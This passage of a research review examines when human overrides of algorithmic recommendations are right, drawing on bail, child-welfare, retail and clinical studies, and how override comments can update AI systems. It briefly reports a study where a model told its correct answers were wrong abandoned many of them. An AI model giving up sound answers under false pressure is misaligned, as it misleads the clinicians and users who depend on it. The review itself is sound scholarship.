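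Two things make it hard to tell whether these overrides were right. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a strict judge may see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, not by choosing better. To account for strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's choices with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

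That still requires an estimate of how the detained defendants would have behaved. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges, then extended the line to 100% to estimate how much misconduct would occur if a judge released everyone below that score.

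On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random. The second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

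The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Because the 90% figure counts judges rather than overrides, even a judge with a poor record may have made many good overrides. The figure also depends on misconduct being the right standard. Under that city's law, judges are to consider nothing else, but some may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who more frequently overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires.

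### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better, though in unusual circumstances. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

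Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The workers couldn't see the correct score, so they must have noticed the danger in some other way. The results of the investigations supported their judgment. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

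Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating those calls. They investigated 66% of all calls with the label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they overrode the label somewhat more often when it was wrong but still followed it in most of those cases.

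This evidence has limits. The first comparison uses the tool's own corrected score as its standard, and the decision to open a case is another professional judgment. The workers also had advantages that many operators lack. They had heard the call, could look up the records the tool was misreading, and had done the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

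### Merchants deciding what to stock

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how merchants' overrides affected profit at a company that sells replacement car parts. The merchants could override the software's decisions about which products to remove from particular stores. For each product, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products. This is probably because the software has little sales history for new products.

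A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm. One possible reason for the difference is that these merchants corrected a forecast and left the final calculation to the software, whereas the earlier merchants overruled the final decision. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

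The gain from overrides also varied widely between products. According to the experiment's web appendix, about two-thirds of the net gain came from the tenth of products with the highest total margin. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, overrides reduced profits. Merchants overrode the forecast at similar rates whether or not it helped. Among established products, they changed it for 82% of high-margin items and 79% of low-margin ones, but increased profits only on the high-margin items.

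### Private information or noise

Operators can override a system because they have private information, meaning they know something relevant that the system does not. They can also override out of habit, in reaction to something irrelevant, or because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Statisticians call this unhelpful variation noise. In a log, an override based on a new laboratory result looks the same as one made because the operator always clicks past that screen. Masud and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms can make overriding habitual.

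The bail study estimates what judges would have decided without private information. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the data that the algorithm also had. They did this separately for the judges most likely to do worse than the algorithm (the low-skill group) and for the rest, whom they call high-skill. The two groups' predicted decisions would have led to almost the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than predicted, so the information they added from outside the shared data was useful, while the low-skill judges did worse than predicted because they added mostly noise.

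Some of the noise in low-skill judges' decisions has identifiable sources. These judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is very informative about risk. After a hearing in which a different defendant was accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

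Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked much the same in the data. An engineer could not have told the good overrides from the bad ones by reading the log, and would have needed the outcomes. (Estimating the skill of individual operators is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

For the merchants, the same question has an answer in algebra. Let *e* be the error in the software's forecast and *h* the merchant's adjustment, so that the error after the override is *e* + *h*. Its variance is

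$$\text{Var}(e+h) = \text{Var}(e) + \text{Var}(h) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e,h)$$

Every adjustment adds variance of its own, Var(*h*). Adjustments help only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative. The covariance has to be below −½Var(*h*) for the benefit to exceed the added noise. Kesavan and colleagues report an added variance of 2,361, which puts that threshold at about −1,180, and a covariance of −2,065. Twice the covariance is about −4,130, so the overrides reduced the variance by roughly 1,770 overall. The merchants had real information, but more than half of its benefit only offset the noise their own adjustments added.

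Operators with good information can also combine it badly with the system's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

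Outside pressure also affects whether judges override. The companion paper *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm get less of the blame if something goes wrong. If so, an acceptance is weaker evidence of the judge's opinion of the defendant than it seems.

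### When the system is usually right

Many of the drug alerts that doctors override are false alarms, so a doctor who dismisses them without much thought will often be right. The same doctor would do badly with a more accurate system. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the operator rejects. The chance that a rejected recommendation was actually wrong is

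$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{(1-a)\,d}{(1-a)\,d + a f}$$

Take an operator who rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Chance that an overridden one was wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 30% |
| 99% | 7% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. In practice, people may override less as a system improves. If this operator rejected only 1% of right recommendations while still catching 80% of the wrong ones, the figure in the last row would rise to 45%. But an operator who has stopped expecting errors may also catch fewer of them.

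A recent experiment on ear disease comes close to the third row. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI that was right about the main diagnosis 95% of the time. The doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. Doctors switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 31.7% of the time.

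Experience did not prevent this. Professors of ear medicine were the most accurate without help (79%, against 65% for senior trainees), but when the AI's answer differed from their own, they rejected it about twice as often as senior trainees did. With help, the professors reached 90% and the senior trainees 94%. However, the doctors saw only still images and had no patient to examine or question, so they had no private information to draw on. The researchers also excluded every image on which their two reference experts disagreed, which probably removed many cases where a doctor might have had good reason to doubt the AI.

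Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, commented on clinicians' notes as they wrote them. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had given its most serious warning, and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 of the 1,000 cases. Even if those included all 82 cases with lower-rated advice, clinicians rejected at least 150 pieces of advice that the panel considered sound.

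The panel also judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. This figure covers all 1,000 decisions, so it is not an error rate for overrides. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice fully or in part. It is also unclear whether ignoring the advice did much harm. About 2% of patients had a treatment failure within 14 days whether or not their clinician had the AI, with no significant difference between the groups.

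In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the city's algorithm, a simple points scale. When they compared the same judges' decisions with a more accurate machine learning model, the share rose to 95%. The judges had never seen that model's recommendations, so this does not show how they would have responded to them.

High rates of appropriate overrides in the older literature on drug alerts are therefore weak grounds for trusting overrides of a much better system. An override can still be useful when it is probably mistaken. In the 95% row of the table, an override raises the chance that the recommendation was wrong from 5% to 30%, which justifies a second look at the case but not training the system to do the opposite. A system with high average accuracy can also be weak in some areas, such as products with no sales history or families whose records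 a broken query has turned into zeros. Overrides in those areas deserve more trust than the average suggests, if someone can identify the areas.

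## How a written reason can change a system

Suppose the pharmacist was right to reject the drug, and the comment "kidney function too low" is true. The engineers can then learn from the comment roughly what was wrong with the recommendation, whereas the rejection alone would show only that something was wrong. In theory, this can save a lot of trial and error. How much it saves in practice depends on how accurate the comments are and on the method the engineers use to update the system from them.

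### How much a reason adds to a rejection

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a piece of text in return. Every action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never receives it. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how things work, and is given the reward each action would have if a given hypothesis were true.

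The text becomes useful through a hypothesis verifier, which takes an action, the text received in response and one hypothesis. It returns 0 if the text is consistent with the hypothesis and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. Each piece of text can rule out some hypotheses, though one that passes may still be false. In the pharmacist's case, the drug might be unsuitable because of the patient's kidneys, another medicine or its price. A rejection without a reason is consistent with all three explanations, while "kidney function too low" rules out the last two.

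A worked example in the paper shows how large the difference can be. The learner has to find an *L*-step solution, with *S* options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

| What the learner is told after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 |
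| How to correct the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The full correct solution | a constant | 1 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude. They roughly measure the longest series of attempts in which hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback can still disagree about the next attempt's reward. With 10 options for each of 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions, and feedback of "wrong" eliminates only one of them. A learner that is told which step failed first can work out the steps one at a time, in about 10 tries each. If it is also given the correction, it needs about one try per step.

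Most useful override comments resemble the second row, because they identify a problem without giving the answer. A pharmacist who halves the dose gives feedback closer to the third row. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure of difficulty, learning from text is never harder than learning from rewards, as long as the text distinguishes between hypotheses that imply different rewards. If the text is random, this guarantee doesn't hold and the difficulty is infinite.

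An experiment with language models suggests a similar conclusion. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model criticise a smaller model's answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They then replaced each critique with a single sentence that gave only the verdict, correct or incorrect. The smaller model generally learned less from the verdicts. But when the training method merely showed the model the critiques and let it try again, it learned to use criticism on the logic puzzles but gained almost no advantage on first attempts, when it had no criticism to work from.

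### When comments mislead the learner

Xu and colleagues' results depend on three assumptions. The learner must know which actions would be good under each hypothesis, and it must have a verifier that can interpret the text. The text must also be *unbiased*, which means that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well, on average, as any other.

Text can contain random mistakes and still be unbiased. If pharmacists occasionally type the wrong reason at random, the true hypothesis receives some penalties, but fewer than the others. Systematic mistakes are far more damaging. Suppose clinicians keep rejecting a sound recommendation because they have no time to counsel the patient. The menu has no option for that, so 80 of every 100 choose "contraindicated", and the other 20 explain in free text that they are too busy. The hypothesis that the drug is unsafe for these patients has an average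 penalty of 0.2, and the true hypothesis, that the drug is suitable but the visits are too short, has one of 0.8. Xu and colleagues' algorithm discards hypotheses whose average penalty is too far above the lowest, so it would discard the true one. More comments would not help, because the averages would stay the same.

Real override menus can easily produce this kind of error. For example, the menu in the kidney disease trial had no option except "other" for doctors who thought the advice was wrong.

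The assumption applies to the comments and the verifier together. If engineers know that hurried clinicians choose "contraindicated" even when it is false, they can build a verifier that penalises neither hypothesis when that reason is given. The system then learns nothing about safety from the comment, but it no longer learns something false. To build such a verifier, engineers need to know how often people give each reason when it is false.

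The theory's learner also has two advantages over a hospital system. It gets text after every action, whereas in Riyadh only about one override in a thousand came with a comment that had any content. It can also try an action just to see what feedback it gets. That is harmless in Battleship and Minesweeper, the games Xu and colleagues used to test their algorithm, but a hospital can't recommend a doubtful drug to find out what the pharmacist will say.

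### Editing a rule

Methods for using a comment differ in how long its effect lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), points out that the same sentence can improve a single answer or, through training, change every later one. Only lasting changes count as updates here.

The simplest method is for people to change the system themselves. Somebody at the hospital reads a pharmacist's comment, "kidney function too low", opens the case and finds that the patient's kidney function was 24, on a scale where 90 or more is normal. The system's rule allowed the drug down to 15. The prescribing guidance for this invented drug sets the limit at 30, so they raise the system's limit to match. If the system uses a language model, they can add a sentence to its prompt, the standing instructions that it receives with every case. Because a person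 checks whether the pharmacist was right, a mistaken comment is less likely to change the system. The disadvantage is that investigating a case takes much longer than the few seconds needed to read a comment.

Software can do some of the drafting. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 159 records of cancer drug trials. Many questions require information that the records imply but do not state, such as a drug's class. When an expert corrects an answer, the system writes a short program that would have produced the right answer, tests it and saves it for similar questions.

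The team simulated corrections on 299 questions by supplying the reference answers. The system produced 24 programs from them and saved 72 approved database queries. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score (which combines the share of correct values it finds with the share of its values that are correct) rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. When the corrections covered only half of the trials, its accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so it had learned more than the answers themselves.

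The corrections made the system much worse at one type of question. Before them, it had correctly answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which restrict a tumour's blood supply. Afterwards, it applied a rule learned from a neighbouring type of question, and its score fell from 100% to 5.9%. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. The system misapplied a rule even though the corrections came from an answer key, so approval would be at least as necessary with real comments.

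Language models can also rewrite their own instructions after a failure, with erratic results. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) compares two ways of revising a playbook of seven modules, rewriting all of it or editing one module. Editing one module broke 0.6 percentage points fewer correct answers than the full rewrite for a Qwen model, too small a difference to rely on, and 2.4 points more for a Phi model. In a test where the researchers planted a bad rule in the playbook, knowing where to edit helped a great deal, even without relevant feedback. Qwen repaired 65% of the resulting failures when it edited only the module they had picked out and 8% when it rewrote everything, with feedback about an unrelated type of task in both cases.

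### Storing the comment

Engineers can save the comment as a note instead of turning it into a rule. The next time the system considers this drug, software searches the notes, finds "kidney function too low" and adds it to the model's input, without changing the model.

Models often fail to follow notes they have been given. For *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 corrections from real sessions with coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software). They built 19 tasks with 29 checks on whether an agent followed a preference that a user had stated earlier. Without any record of past corrections, six models followed 31.6% of the preferences on average. With notes retrieved by a memory system called Mem0, they followed 42.5%. Giving them all the rules in plain language raised the figure to 55.0%, and giving them only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%).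 The models did best, at 70.1%, when each rule specified when it applied and software checked the result.

TellOnce, their system for producing such rules, works out what the user wants changed, in which situations and with what exceptions. Where possible, it also creates a test that the agent's work must pass. If the meaning or scope of a correction is still unclear, the rule stays inactive. In one benchmark with simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of the learned preferences on new tasks with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% with the best rival memory system and 100% with no memory. That is a large improvement, but still far too many violations for a rule about drug safety. A hospital would do better to have ordinary software compare each recommendation with the latest kidney result.

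Tayal and colleagues warn that a poor note causes the same mistake each time the system retrieves it, and that old notes mislead when circumstances change. For example, a note about a temporary kidney problem that was accurate in March may keep the patient from getting a useful drug in June, after the problem has resolved.

### Training on a corrected answer

The other methods change the model's weights, so the comment no longer has to be in the input. In one method, a person or a second language model uses the pharmacist's comment to rewrite the rejected output, changing "start the drug" to "do not start the drug, because kidney function is 24". Engineers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a fairly small set of examples) so that it is more likely to produce the rewritten version for the same patient data.

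Training on a pharmacist's override goes wrong if the pharmacist saw a kidney result that is missing from the patient data. The training example then pairs a normal-looking record with advice to withhold the drug, so the model learns to withhold it from patients who look healthy. Engineers need to add the missing result to the example before they train on it.

A rewritten answer also tends to contain more than the correction. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) gives an example from image generation. When an image missed something in the user's request, an AI critic wrote a fuller description of the scene, which was used to guide the image model during training. The model learned the critic's preferences in scenery and began replacing plain backgrounds, while one of the training methods barely improved how well its images matched the requests. Telling the critic to be restrained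 did not prevent this. Similarly, if a language model rewrites the pharmacist's rejected recommendation, it may suggest a substitute drug that the pharmacist never mentioned, and training would then teach that suggestion too.

Engineers often fine-tune a model only on the rewritten answers that are correct. Song and colleagues found that this worked less well than their own method, which also learns from failed rewrites. After a critique, the model tries again, and the training compares the grade of the second answer with the average grade of the first attempts. If the second answer scores above that average, the training makes the model more likely to give it as a first attempt, and if it scores below, less likely. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, the model solved 5.8% of problems before training, 37.3% after training on grades alone and 80.2% after training with critiques. The gains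 in mathematics were much smaller, for instance from 52.6% to 54.8% on one test. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it taught, so some of the improvement may reflect the critic's greater knowledge. The method also needs a grade for every answer, which a hospital rarely has.

A preference pair keeps both versions, with the corrected output marked as better than the rejected one. Engineers can use such pairs to train a reward model. They can also skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, or DPO. DPO puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. If $y^+$ is the corrected output, $y^-$ the rejected one and $x$ the patient data, training makes the following quantity as large as possible (leaving out a scaling factor):

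$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Each ratio compares the probability of an output after training with its probability before. Training raises the corrected output's ratio relative to the rejected one's, but the formula doesn't identify which difference between the two outputs mattered. If the corrected version is also shorter, the model may learn to write shorter recommendations. The written reason, "kidney function too low", affects training only through the text that somebody wrote in response to it.

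### Training on the difference a comment makes

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher's input includes extra information, such as the pharmacist's comment. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to learn from whatever a user writes next, without a rewritten answer or a grade.

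Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. The method takes the answer that the model has already given and calculates the probability of every token twice, once with the user's follow-up message in the input and once without it. The training signal for token $y_i$ is the difference between the logarithms:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

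Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the follow-up message and $y_{<i}$ is the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model gave the word "start" a probability of 60% in the rejected recommendation. With the expert's comment "kidney function too low" in the input, the probability drops to 15%. The signal is ln(0.15/0.60), or about −1.39, so training makes the word less likely. If the word "daily" has a probability of 90% either way, its signal is zero and does not push its probability up or down. On average, training moves the model towards the answers it would give with the comment in its input.

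In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a redundant explanation, and the user complains. The complaint can count against only the extra words, whereas a single rejection of the whole answer would also count against the YES.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares chatbot answers, but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Neither Olmo model gained as much as two points on any benchmark. To check that the gains came from the users' messages, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the chatbots' replies alone. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some replies came from older and weaker models.

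The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. With the same number of unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. Irrelevant messages did little harm. The signals were close to zero when a user who had asked for an email next asked for the product of 27 and 4. Likewise, an override comment like "Gjgfh" should have little effect, though the researchers did not test such nonsense.

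The method also adapts quickly to individuals. After training on 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. In a hospital, a system that adapts this quickly could pick up one pharmacist's excessive caution within weeks.

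Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method maximises the hidden reward of the user giving the feedback. It therefore trains the system to satisfy the operator, which can do damage when the operator is wrong. They also warn that the method cannot distinguish honest users from users who want to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

Self-distillation will also make the model worse if the model revises its answer to fit a false comment. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was told its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A model like this could easily drop a sound recommendation after learning from the comment of a pharmacist who had misread an old result.

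### Helping the model find its mistake

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the teacher the user's message unchanged. In other experiments, models learned more from feedback that pointed to where they had gone wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems in three ways. The model got 19.7% of its test answers right after training on right-or-wrong grades, 30.6% after self-distillation with a reference solution, and 35.8% after self-distillation with a step-by-step critique of its own work. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the model's, so training with it penalized steps that the model had got right. The test had only 30 problems, and the scores come from the best point in each training run, so the exact gaps mean little.

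*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) examines the signals in wrong solutions. With a reference solution in the input, the signals at the first error hardly differed from those elsewhere. The signals at the first error changed much more when the input contained a critique that quoted the faulty sentence and explained what was wrong with it. The quote mainly helped locate the error, and the explanation mainly pushed the model away from it. Such critiques are hard to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 pointed to a place within five sentences of an error in 57–67% of the wrong solutions, and a small model criticising its own work did so in about 20%.

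The pharmacist's comment "Kidney function too low" explains the override but does not quote the line where the model treated last year's test result as current. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model should work out how the feedback relates to its failed attempt before training on the result. Here, the model would go back through its reasoning and attach the comment to the faulty line.

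The software company Cursor used a targeted method of this kind to train its commercial coding model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a coding session may include hundreds of actions, so a single bad one hardly affects the grade for the whole session. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point, which makes the wrong choice less likely and a valid one more likely. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the reminder, for that turn only. Cursor applied this method to several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, but gives no figures for how much it helped. Cursor also constructs the hints itself, so they are probably much cleaner than comments from busy operators.

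Another approach is to have the model predict the feedback. The pharmacist's system would learn to produce "kidney function too low" from the patient's data and its own recommendation. Song and colleagues found that adding this task to training raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves to 88.0%. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined prediction with self-distillation. On simulated customer-service tasks, their smaller model's success rate was 27.2% before training, 30.4% after self-distillation alone and 38.7% after the combination. Giving the teacher more information, in the form of true outcomes and explicit success labels, lowered the success rate of self-distillation alone to 22.5%.

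The feedback in Guo and colleagues' experiments came from software tools, which report what actually happened. But a model that learned to predict clinicians' comments would also learn their habits, including when they click "will monitor" without meaning it. Its predictions could still help spot recommendations that need a second look. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to produce answers that fit a given comment, then prompting it for answers that fit a favourable one. With override comments, this would mean asking the model directly for recommendations that pharmacists are likely to praise.

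### One patient, one drug or every drug

The pharmacist's comment could apply only to one patient this morning, to this drug in anyone with weak kidneys, or to every drug that the kidneys clear. Pharmacists will have to keep typing the same comment if the system applies it too narrowly, but if the system applies it too broadly, patients with weak kidneys will miss out on drugs that are safe for them.

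Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this problem in *RLVF*. They wrote or generated 100 comments that should apply only in some situations, such as a request to answer Python coding questions with nothing but code. They then tested Mistral-7B, a small model of the time, on questions where the comment applied and questions where it did not. Some of the questions where it did not apply were deliberately similar to those where it did, such as a request to recommend C++ libraries.

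| Method | Change where the comment applied (higher is better) | Change where it did not (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Preference pairs alone (DPO) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Preference pairs alone changed the model's behaviour more where the comment did not apply than where it did. C3PO adds counterexamples. A language model invents questions that the comment covers and similar questions that it doesn't, and the engineers add unrelated questions from an existing collection. Training uses preference pairs for the first group and teaches the model to keep its original answers for the rest. The model is so old that the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but a hospital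 could design its tests the same way. It could test its system on the same drug in a patient with a kidney function of 20, the same drug in a patient with healthy kidneys, and a drug that the liver clears in a patient with weak kidneys. Only the first recommendation should change.

Newer models still apply stored preferences too widely. *PairPref* (2026) tests them on pairs of situations in which the same preference is on topic but should affect only one answer. With 16 preferences in memory, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used the preference in 78.9% of the situations that called for it and 22.9% of those that did not. A relevance filter barely helped because it marked both situations as relevant in 98.6% of pairs. A hospital system that searched its notes by drug name would likewise find "kidney function too low" for every patient who might take the drug, including those with healthy kidneys.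 *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) therefore treats whether to apply or suppress each stored preference as a separate decision in each case.

Models can also apply a lesson too narrowly. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models did worse in new situations where the reason behind a user's stated preference still applied than in the situations the user had described. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped several of the models. A hospital system with the same weakness might learn to avoid one drug and then recommend a closely related drug that the kidneys also clear.

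Some comments express a personal preference and should not affect other people. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes guidelines for checking whether an AI has separated reports of an objective error, such as dangerous advice, from matters of taste, such as "make it shorter". Treating a matter of taste as an error counts as "false universality". The pharmacist's comment would be hard to classify from its wording, because it sounds like a report of an objective error even if this pharmacist simply prefers a stricter cut-off than everyone else.

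If the pharmacist never said which cases a reason applies to, no training method can recover that information. Someone has to find it in prescribing guidance or ask the pharmacist. One short follow-up question, such as whether the pharmacist would reject the drug for anyone with this test result, might be worth the interruption, especially after a substantive comment.

### Undoing and checking an update

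The methods also differ in how easily people can find a bad update and remove it.

| Method | How to undo it | What sets its scope | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rule or prompt | Restore the old text | The wording, though a model may misapply a prompt | The rule itself |
| Stored note | Delete the note | The search, and the model's use of what it finds | The note and when the system retrieved it |
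| Fine-tuning on a rewritten output | Return to earlier weights | The choice of training examples | The examples, and behaviour on test cases |
| Preference pair | Return to earlier weights | The pairs and any counterexamples | The pairs, and behaviour on test cases |
| Self-distillation | Return to earlier weights, or train on opposite feedback | How the comment changes the model's probabilities | The signal for each token, and behaviour on test cases |

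Returning to earlier weights also removes everything the model has learned since. Stephan and colleagues' work suggests a way to avoid this. For each comment, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can add to the model. When they combined adapters for two comments, the model followed both almost as well as it had followed each alone. In principle, a hospital could then remove the adapter for one bad comment and keep the rest. But Stephan and colleagues tried only ten pairs of comments, and a hospital might have hundreds of comments.

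Changes to the weights can also affect unrelated abilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues found few losses from self-distillation. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments, plain self-distillation lowered a small model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from 34.4 to 31.0, while their combined method left it unchanged. Reading the comments or the signals for individual tokens would not reveal such a loss.

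For the pharmacist's comment, the best method depends on why the recommendation was wrong. If the system had last year's test result, the hospital should fix the supply of laboratory data, because retraining would only hide the fault. If the cut-off was too lenient, one comment and a check of the prescribing guidance are enough to justify editing the rule. Training makes more sense when many comments reflect a judgment that nobody can put into a rule, such as which frail patients are too weak for a treatment, although those comments are also the hardest to check against the facts.

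## What changed where organisations acted on the feedback

Hospitals that act on override comments mostly have people read them and fix the rules by hand. Companies whose AI systems draft text or answer questions are more likely to use the feedback to retrain a model.

### Broken rules behind angry comments

A student researcher reviewing overridden alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed by chance that some of the comments were angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the systematic check of the group's alert rules that followed. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of them drew at least ten comments each. A reviewer compared up to 50 comments per rule with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the conclusions.

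Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, meaning they had fired at least once contrary to their own stated logic. Some of these may have misfired only rarely. Another 13 worked as designed but did not account for something important in the chart. The reviewers found no fault in the other 45. The comments therefore exposed faults in 75 rules, more than a quarter of those in use. But the team did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments, and override comments can't reveal an alert that fails to appear when it should.

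One of the broken rules warned doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor replied, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3." The potassium field sometimes contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample, and the word set off the alert. After the repair, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule prompted doctors to order blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests. The team excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts hardly changed.

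### Why counting was not enough

Aaron and colleagues also tested whether software could pick out the faulty rules. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways and counted the faulty ones in each top 20. A random order would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

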